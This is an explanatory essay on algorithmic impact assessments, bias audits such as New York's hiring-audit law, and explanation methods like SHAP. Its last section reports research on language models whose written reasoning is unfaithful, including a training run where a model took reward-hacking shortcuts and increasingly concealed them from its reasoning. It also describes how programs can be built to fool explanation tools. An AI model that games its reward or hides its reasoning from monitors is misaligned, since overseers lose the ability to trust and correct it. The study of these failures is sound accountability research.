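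But an average could hide the problem that worries the researchers. Suppose that before the system is launched, 100 applicants each wait 200 days. Afterwards, the 70 with routine applications wait 100 days and the 30 with complex ones wait 260. The average falls to 148 days, although 30 people wait two months longer. The department could settle the question by publishing each group's waiting times before and after the launch.

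The published assessment doesn't give readers enough information to judge for themselves. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation, and the department didn't publish many of the documents the assessment refers to, such as those on bias testing. The assessment discusses testing for gender bias but contains little about nationality or wealth, which many applicants suspect affect their chances.

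The benefits office could use the same reasoning. Its program only ranks claims, and an investigator makes every final decision, so the team might rate the effect on claimants' rights "little to no impact". But the office stops payments during a check, so a claimant loses a month's money just by being put in the queue. The team would notice this if it also rated what happens to a claimant between the ranking and the decision.

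### Whether assessments change how people work

In 2021 Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted many of these problems but still cautiously supported assessments. He started from the fact that a company knows much more about its own system than a regulator does, so a rule requiring an assessment has to rely on the company's knowledge and, to some extent, its good faith.

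Companies want to make money and avoid being sued, so when they receive a broad legal duty to think about harm, they tend to turn it into something managers can run, such as a form, a training course and a signature. The form may satisfy the lawyers without changing the product. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will quickly lead companies to design safer systems. He expects more from their other purpose, recording what a company knew and why it made its choices. Even imperfect records can help people write better rules later. Over time, assessing systems may also change what engineers see as part of their job.

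The streaming study supports the starting point, since only people inside the company were likely to know about rules such as the minimum number of tracks. But some teams didn't understand the old systems they had inherited, so a regulator who relies on a company's knowledge may be relying on knowledge the company has lost. A useful rule would require the company to find out how a system works before continuing to use it, or at least to publish the questions it can't answer.

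Good evidence also shows that organisations turn duties into routines. Some of the privacy professionals described brief assessments that came close to box-ticking. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in a small group of studies on finance, recruitment and health care, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. These organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it.

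At the streaming company, however, teams mostly reported shortages of time, data and knowledge as obstacles, so avoiding liability may not be the main reason assessments are shallow. If fear of lawsuits is the cause, a regulator could protect companies that report problems honestly. That protection won't help much if the company lacks engineers to do the work, in which case managers need to set aside staff for it.

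Routines can also help an organisation look for problems when there is no public outcry, provided that someone has the time and skill to deal with what they find. In studies from before 2023, developers often tested for bias only after a public scandal or because one colleague cared about it, and some discovered problems by chance. Later studies describe companies with regular tests and specialist staff. Product managers and data scientists have also adapted fairness checklists to fit their existing work.

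The evidence on how useful assessment records are is mixed. Das and colleagues could challenge the "little to no impact" rating only because the immigration department had published it. The assessment may have understated the effects of waiting, but it gave critics a specific claim to dispute, much as Selbst hoped. This benefit is smaller when an organisation keeps its assessment private. A regulator can still ask to see it, but several of the privacy professionals said that regulators rarely follow up.

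Deng and colleagues offer the best evidence that people's thinking has changed. Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, while later studies found much wider awareness. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. European participants in several studies traced their awareness, especially of privacy, to the GDPR, which suggests a legal duty can influence how people think about their work.

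This doesn't show that impact assessments caused the shift. News coverage, company policies and other parts of the GDPR may have mattered more. Selbst also co-authored the review, so it isn't a fully independent test of his argument.

Greater awareness also hasn't made people competent. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that staff lacked expertise or training, including some staff whose job was to make AI responsible. In one study, developers tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex. This often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. Similarly, if the benefits office deleted the field for seasonal work, its program could still identify seasonal workers from their changing monthly incomes. In another study, people ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding the tests, then used selected results to argue that their system was fair.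 An assessment that checks only whether a team has tested for bias would give both groups credit.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Better evidence would require more experiments. An organisation with 40 planned systems could choose 20 at random to assess during early design and assess the other 20 shortly before launch. Researchers could count how many designs changed in each group and, a year later, how many people each group of systems had harmed. Every system would still be assessed before use, as the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The organisation would learn whether starting early makes enough difference to justify the extra work.

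## Algorithmic audits: testing what the assessment only predicts

An organisation that counts the people its systems have harmed is already doing part of an audit. The benefits office's impact assessment predicts that honest seasonal workers will face more fraud checks than other honest claimants. An auditor can test this prediction by running the program on old claims before launch or by examining what happened to real claimants afterwards.

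### How an internal audit proceeds

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a detailed audit procedure by Raji, Smart and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google. They designed it for a company's own auditors to use before launch, because outside auditors usually arrive after a system has affected people. The procedure has five stages, each with its own documents. The paper illustrates it with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

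In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles it has to satisfy and how similar systems have gone wrong elsewhere. They hardly examine the software, but they do write a social impact assessment, which covers much the same ground as an algorithmic one. At the benefits office, an auditor could start from the project team's assessment, as long as she questioned it before relying on it.

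In the next stage, mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. Decisions that each seem reasonable can cause problems in combination. For example, one benefits team might treat changes in income as suspicious, while another discards old claims with incomplete earnings records, including many from honest seasonal workers. The auditors also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering in which they list the ways the system could fail and the effects of each failure, then decide which failures to test for first.

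The auditors then collect documents, using a checklist of what the developers should have written. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the developers write it, or they may reconstruct it themselves. The documents can suggest what to test. In the photo collection behind the smile detector, about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so an auditor has reason to test the booth on older customers.

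In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. At the benefits office, they could take a real claim with steady monthly earnings, rearrange the same yearly total into a seasonal pattern and see whether the claim moves up the list. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, using the tests to judge how likely a failure is and the impact assessment to help judge how severe it would be.

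Finally, in the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with their starting principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The smile detector might need more varied photos and a privacy notice. The company might cancel the child abuse tool, since a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The auditors keep a file so that others can reconstruct the main decisions later.

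Raji and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on a real product. They also do not say how close to equal a system's results for different groups should be, which engineers will want to know before they change anything.

### Equal flag rates, unequal errors

Before choosing a limit, the office has to choose what to measure. Suppose again that seasonal workers make 10,000 of the 50,000 claims and that 4% of claims in each group are fraudulent. The program flags 2,500 claims for checking.

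| | Seasonal workers | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Flagged claims | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged claims | 400 | 1,100 |
| **Share of all claims flagged** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Share of honest claims wrongly flagged** | **4.2%** | **2.9%** |
| **Share of flagged claims that were honest** | **80%** | **55%** |

The program flags seasonal workers and other claimants at exactly the same rate, so it passes if that is the criterion. But an honest seasonal worker is about 45% more likely to lose a month's money than another honest claimant. At the other claimants' error rate, the program would have wrongly flagged 275 seasonal workers instead of 400.

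The flag rates don't show this because they include both correct and incorrect flags. The program is worse at recognising fraud among seasonal workers, so more of the 500 claims it flags come from honest people whose earnings look unusual.

In practice, the office wouldn't have all these figures. It learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by checking it, so it knows about the 2,500 flagged claims and very little about the rest. The error rate for honest claimants doesn't depend much on the missing information. If anywhere between 1% and 10% of seasonal workers' claims were fraudulent, the program would have wrongly flagged between 4.0% and 4.4% of the honest ones. But the share of fraud that the program misses could be anything from none to 90% over the same range. To measure that share, investigators would have to check a random sample of unflagged claims too.

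An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find a reassuring one. The office should therefore choose its measures beforehand, and its impact assessment is a good place to record them.

### How assessments and audits feed each other

An auditor who has read the impact assessment knows which groups to compare, which failures to look for and which records the office promised to keep. Without it, she might compare men with women and never think of seasonal workers. Her results then let the office check its forecast. The results in this table are invented:

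| Forecast in the assessment | Audit test | Result | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program will flag seasonal workers more often | Compare flag rates | 5% in both groups | Corrects the forecast |
| It will wrongly flag more honest seasonal workers | Compare error rates among honest claimants | 4.2% against 2.9% | Asks the company to change the program |
| Investigators will trust the ranking over the file | Show investigators identical files with high and low ranks | They suspect fraud more often when the rank is high | Hides the rank until they have read the file |
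| At most one in 100 checked claimants will miss a payment | Count missed payments for three months | Three in 100 | Repairs the payment system |

The first forecast was wrong but useful, because it led the auditor to a group that the program treats badly in another way. The last result shows that a safeguard failed, which the office could not have learned from a form that recorded only whether the safeguard existed.

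All four forecasts in an assessment remain untested without an audit. The audit also depends on the assessment to identify what to test, because an auditor tests only the criterion she was given. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition software, but for years it did not compare accuracy across demographic groups, although its testers had the software and expertise to do so. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the institute therefore overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

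Even with a well-chosen measure, an auditor who examines every claim will miss people who stopped claiming after a check, because they have no claim to examine. An assessor who had talked to former claimants might have warned the auditor to look for people who disappear from the records.

### What insiders and outsiders can find

Internal auditors can examine the training data and earlier versions of the system, and talk to the people who built it. External auditors often see only outputs, because companies protect the rest as trade secrets. An outsider could submit invented claims to the benefits program and compare how it ranks them, but would struggle to discover that somebody had discarded the incomplete earnings records.

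However, internal auditors depend on the organisation they are judging, which Raji, Smart and colleagues concede makes objectivity difficult. Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that employees and hired consultants can't scrutinise a product properly when honest criticism would hurt the company. They cite Google, which they say dismissed researchers who had criticised large language models, and Facebook, which reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. They add that internal auditors, like many of the people who write assessments, may concentrate on risks to the company or its customers, and on problems that are easy to measure.

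Research on general-purpose AI models suggests that developers and outside evaluators each cover things the other misses. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2026) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reports were often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders examined bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information on, for example, where the data came from or who moderated the content, and they said in interviews that they gave these disclosures low priority unless customers asked for them or the law required them.

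Outsiders can also publish what they find. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that the three companies named in the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, had all released new versions within months. These versions had smaller gaps between groups, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, performed worse than the new versions on the same test photographs.

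The companies criticised most sharply improved the most, which suggests that public naming had an effect. But the named companies weren't a random sample, and Amazon and Kairos might have been behind from the start. A company that knows the test can also improve its score more than it improves its product for customers. Publicity works best on companies whose customers can go elsewhere, and people claiming benefits can't choose another benefits office.

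### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to make publication compulsory. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software, in this case software for hiring and promotion. Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

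The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.8. US employment regulators have a long-standing rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice may disadvantage a group. For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

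Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a claim under discrimination law. The impact ratio also ignores errors. If the law covered benefits, the fraud program would have an impact ratio of 1, the best possible result, despite wrongly flagging 400 seasonal workers. Errors are harder to measure in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

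Few employers seem to have published audreports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The searches and a follow-up survey produced audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

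This doesn't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some don't use such software, and others may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

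Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The US rules on high-impact AI give federal agencies a similar way to avoid the requirements.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. The software in the published audits may have been fair, but several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Not publishing could cost an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in it.

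### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is low. Published audits can therefore reveal possible discrimination, even if employers withhold some of the worst.

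But many of the figures are unreliable, because in 83% of the audits some applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and race, the figure was 28%.

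The law also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same software. A company can therefore publish an audit that includes little or no data about its own applicants, even if it sets a much higher cut-off score than the other employers. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. In some of these audits, the auditor gave fictitious applicants randomly generated scores. Such scores will usually look fair because they are unrelated to the applicants, so they can't be used to judge the software.

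Part of the problem is that the law leaves too much to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is particularly difficult because the duty falls on employers, most of which rent the software from a company that controls the model and its training data.

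### Who checks the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department also hadn't consulted the technical experts in another city office.

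The department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, it misdirected 75% of their calls about hiring software. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants also can't complain unless they know that software helped reject them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them.

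The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to search systematically for violations rather than wait for complaints, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, which gives it an interest in strict enforcement, but they report both what the city refused and what it promised.

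Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect a more aggressive department, which has gained money and staff under a new commissioner. Whether this improves oversight of hiring audits will depend partly on how many of those staff can evaluate an audit, since the department missed at least 16 possible problems in reports it had already reviewed.

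### Audit-washing and how to prevent it

A bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, where companies use trivial gestures to look environmentally friendly. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against the company's services during the same period.

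New York's hiring audits offer more recent examples. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that used only test data and had a dashboard showing every result in green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and none of that auditor's published reports recorded a failure. A rejected applicant who saw these reports might reasonably conclude she had no grounds for complaint.

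For *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit by an outside firm. Mökander concludes that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks, but have serious limitations and can create a false sense of security when nobody agrees on what an audit involves. AstraZeneca funded the research, so the favourable part of that conclusion calls for some caution.

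Raji, Xu and colleagues answer the charge of audit-washing by looking at fields with longer experience of auditing, including finance, nursing homes and organic food. They argue that an audit is more likely to be honest if the company doesn't control the choice of auditor or the auditor's pay, if the auditor has guaranteed access to the system and its data, and if a fixed standard determines what to test. They also say the auditor should have to publish the results.

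New York's law meets these conditions only in part. The auditor can have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Access is uncertain, the rules leave important choices open, and employers publish the results on their own websites, where they can replace or remove them. The city's experience is therefore a reason to design audits better, and only weak evidence against auditing itself. Illinois has since gone further on access and publication in its law on the largest AI developers. An obvious improvement for New York would be to require employers to send every audit to a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

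An independent, published audit isn't enough if nobody has to respond to it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights. Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their final report, published in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing obliged it to do more. The German Marshall Fund concludes that damage to a company's reputation is not enough to force reform.

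A fixed standard can also be wrong. If the benefits office's standard required only equal flag rates, an independent auditor with full access would have to approve the program, and could publish the approval in good faith. The office could avoid this by agreeing the measures with claimants' representatives before the auditor sees any results, and by letting the auditor report serious problems that the standard doesn't cover.

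## Explainability: what an account of the system's reasons adds

The audit of the benefits program found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of honest seasonal workers, compared with 2.9% of other honest claimants. These figures don't show the cause of the fault. The program might treat changing incomes as a sign of fraud, or it might rely on something else that many seasonal workers have in common, such as frequent changes of address. To repair the program, the software company needs to know how it reaches its scores. An explanation helps with this only if it is true and the person who receives it can use it.

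### Three explanations of one flagged claim

The earlier claimant's income changed three times in four months, and her joint account with her sister appears on another claim. Suppose she picks fruit in summer and packs parcels before Christmas.

The office could use a *readable model*, as Amsterdam did when it tried out software for selecting welfare applications to investigate. In a simple one, every claim starts with 10 points. Each recent change in income adds 8 points, and a bank account that appears on another claim adds 30. The office checks every claim with 60 or more points, and the woman has 10 + (3 × 8) + 30 = 64. Anyone can redo the sum and see that with two changes of income she would have scored 56 and kept her payment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability in this sense, as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a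 model's behaviour from its structure alone. The office would still have to find out whether so few rules catch enough fraud.

The company may instead sell a program that combines hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow by hand. Separate software can then produce a *post-hoc explanation*, one worked out after the program has given its score. A common type is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number, such as 24 points for the shared account and 16 for the income changes. Other methods look for similar past claims, or for a small change that would have kept the woman off the list.

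The woman needs reasons she can answer. A good letter would explain that a program ranked her claim highly, that an investigator then decided to check it because of the shared account and her changing income, and that a bank statement with both sisters' names on it would settle the question about the account. EU law comes closest to requiring this kind of explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* quotes the GDPR's duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A feature attribution covers only the program's part, so the office must add what the investigator did. The letter can also misrepresent the reasons, for example if the investigator mentions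 the shared account, which sounds like a good reason, but leaves out the income changes that helped put her on the list.

### How SHAP divides a score

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the most used explanation methods. SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the difference between one score and the average score.

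Suppose the company's complex program uses only two inputs, income changes and shared accounts. The average claim scores 20 and the woman's scores 60, so SHAP divides the 40-point difference between the two inputs. This requires estimating how the program would score her claim using only some of her facts. The program can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from other claims and averages the resulting scores.

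| Facts about her claim that SHAP includes | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income changes only | 26 |
| Shared account only | 34 |
| Both | 60 |

SHAP then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order:

1. If the income changes come first, they add 6 points (from 20 to 26), and the shared account adds 34 (from 26 to 60).
2. If the shared account comes first, it adds 14 points (from 20 to 34), and the income changes add 26 (from 34 to 60).
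3. The average for the income changes is (6 + 26) ÷ 2 = 16 points. For the shared account it is (34 + 14) ÷ 2 = 24 points.

The two contributions add up to 40, as they must. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness. The principle is the same with more inputs, but ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the software usually samples the orders or uses a shortcut.

The woman could easily misread the result as a prediction of how her score would change if her circumstances did, but SHAP only divides up the score she received. Separately, the two facts add only 6 and 14 points. The other 20 appear only when both are present, and SHAP gives half to each. If she had her own bank account, her score would therefore fall by roughly 34 points, not the 24 that SHAP attributes to her lack of one.

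The calculation is much shorter for a readable model that adds up points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) calculates an input's contribution by multiplying its weight by its difference from the average. If claimants average half an income change, the woman's three changes contribute 8 × (3 − 0.5) = 20 points. But if the office compares her only with other seasonal workers, who might average three changes, her changes contribute 8 × (3 − 3) = 0. Both figures are correct. An office that reported only the second could give the impression that changing incomes played no part, although they are the reason seasonal workers score higher than everyone else.

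### What explanations add to assessments, audits and appeals

An explanation lets the people who write an impact assessment check a supplier's account of how its product works. Suppose the supplier says that its program mainly detects people who claim under several names. Before buying it, the project team could run it on 500 old claims and look at how much each factor contributed to each score. If income changes contribute more than shared accounts to most of the high scores, the team has a reason to reject the supplier's description and to raise its own rating of the risk to seasonal workers.

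Without access to the program, the team may have to rely on a description too general to check. Mehta and colleagues found that a completed Canadian assessment of a tool for reading employee reviews contained little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. They also describe a Chinese filing system, created after delivery workers went on strike over their algorithmic schedules, that requires companies to write about their design choices. Two researchers read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part said.

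Auditors can use attributions to look for the cause of a fault they have measured. In the benefits audit, they could examine the attributions for the scores of the 400 honest seasonal workers whom the program wrongly flagged. If income changes contribute heavily to most of these scores, the auditors know to vary incomes in their next test. They still need that test, because an attribution only suggests a cause and can be misleading.

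An explanation shows the claimant which facts to answer. The woman can prove that the account is joint and argue that changes of income are normal in her work. If the letter gave no reasons, she might send the office her payslips and not mention her sister.

The impact assessment can supply part of the explanation. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, argue that lawyers have focused too narrowly on whether individuals have a right to an explanation. The GDPR also requires organisations to examine whole systems through data protection impact assessments, and Kaminski and Malgieri want these assessments to produce "multi-layered explanations". *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, a shorter version of the argument, lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it treats groups,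 and legal justifications of individual decisions.

At the benefits office, the general layer might be a public page on what the program is for, what data it uses and what investigators do with the ranking. At the group layer, the office could report that the program flags honest seasonal workers about 45% more often than other honest claimants, a pattern the woman couldn't see from her own letter. At the individual layer, the office would give her the reasons for her check and the law that allows it to withhold her money.

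The argument depends on organisations sharing their assessments, which the GDPR generally leaves to them. An assessment written before launch also can't contain the reasons for a decision on a claim that arrives a year later. Kaminski and Malgieri treat explanation as a circular process, which suggests that the office could record the reasons it gives claimants and use them when it next revises the assessment. If hundreds of letters mentioned changing incomes, the team would have evidence about seasonal workers that it lacked at the start.

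### Why correct methods give different reasons

Two methods can explain the same output very differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means both methods ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, compared SHAP with LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple model to the outputs. The two methods' overall lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Depending on the method, a lender could have told the same customers that home ownership mattered most or that ten other inputs mattered more.

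Explanation methods can even differ on whether an input raised or lowered the output. Rawal and colleagues describe a program that gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. According to SHAP, the patient's age raised the probability, but according to their own method, Rule of Thumb, it lowered it. SHAP alters an input and measures how the program's output changes. Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing the input helps someone predict the output. Rawal and colleagues have an interest in showing that their method differs from its rivals, but a patient who received only one of these explanations would have no way of knowing that the other existed.

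The explanation also depends on which model the organisation chose. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type usually had similar rankings, while tree-based and linear models often didn't. In one example, both kinds of model rated a defendant high-risk, but one put most weight on previous convictions and the other on age. If the benefits company replaced its decision trees with a linear model, the woman could stay on the list but receive a different main reason.

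The way an organisation records its data can by itself change the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped exact ages into bands. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP figure for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The overall ranking of inputs barely changed. An auditor who averages thousands of cases may therefore get steadier results than a claimant who asks about one. However, the credit study shows that changing the method can reorder the overall ranking too.

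Better software won't remove all of these disagreements. Sarpong and Commey cite a mathematical result that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that every method rests on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. As with its audit measures, the benefits office should choose its attribution method and comparison group before it sees any results.

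### Explanations that conceal discrimination

A dishonest supplier could build a program to produce innocent-looking explanations. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on predicting income and reoffending in which SHAP and LIME consistently produced fair-looking explanations for models that discriminated. The models lost very little accuracy.

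A developer can hide a discriminatory rule from SHAP and LIME because these methods test a model on artificial cases. Replacing some of a claimant's details with other people's can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of earnings. A program could recognise such odd combinations, score them by a harmless rule, and use the discriminatory rule for real people. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

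An outside auditor without access to the real program may train a *mimic model*, which imitates the program's outputs, and explain that model instead. Rawal and colleagues show that a different mimic can produce a different explanation, so a company could dispute the auditor's findings by producing its own mimic.

The review concludes that auditors can learn something from explanations, but methods applied from outside can offer only limited guarantees. A direct count of errors is much harder to manipulate in this way. If the benefits program wrongly flags seasonal workers more often than other claimants, the records of real claims will show the gap even if every explanation mentions only shared bank accounts. An auditor who finds a large gap but only innocent-looking explanations should ask to inspect the program itself.

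### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Whether an explanation helps an investigator notice a program's errors, as organisations often hope, depends a good deal on how the explanation is designed. Researchers call accepting an AI system's incorrect output *overreliance*. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews experiments in which AI errors misled people, especially when explanations were too complex or didn't make uncertainty clear. In one study it cites, a wrong visual explanation combined with a wrong written one could doubly mislead people, but people were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. The same study found that explanations of causes helped people recognise unreliable advice.

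*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, measured how people used AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. When the advice was right, explanations raised the rate at which people followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that explanations increase overreliance, but it offers no evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong.

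In the same experiment, however, participants who saw separate advice for each type of input overrode wrong advice measurably less often than those who saw one combined recommendation. People may take a detailed breakdown as a sign of careful work.

The benefits program makes many more false accusations than most advisers would. Of the 2,500 claims it flags, 1,500 are honest. If investigators could drop a flag after reading the file, and behaved like the people in the experiment, explanations would lead them to pursue 47 more of the 1,000 fraudulent claims (746 instead of 699). They would also check about 34 more of the 1,500 honest claimants (dropping about 566 flags instead of 600), although this figure is uncertain. Explanations that make people follow advice more often are most useful when the advice is usually right.

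*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into explaining the system and encouraging people to consider the evidence for themselves. The office could combine them. If it already hides the rank until an investigator has read the file, it could also hide the program's reasons until she has written down her own view. It could show her the bank records behind the flag first, so she could notice the sisters' surname before reading that the account had added 24 points.

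### Whether a language model's written reasoning is true

The office might replace the program with a large language model that reads each file and writes a paragraph about why the file looks suspicious. Many such models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than a list of attributions, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

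*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether Lota, in Chile, is larger than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo is larger than Lota. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself, yet it may write a plausible argument each time. The paper reports this kind of rationalisation at a rate of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. Both models are now old, but the large gap between them suggests that an office can't assume one model's written reasoning is as reliable as another's.

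Another kind of test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint discloses doing so. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every Claude model tested was more likely to disclose following a hint when the hint was wrong. Many newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models tested, show users only a summary of their reasoning. A benefits office that bought one of these models would have to trust that the summary matches the reasoning, as well as trusting the reasoning itself.

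Training can make written reasoning less truthful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which were ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model used words connected with shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start.

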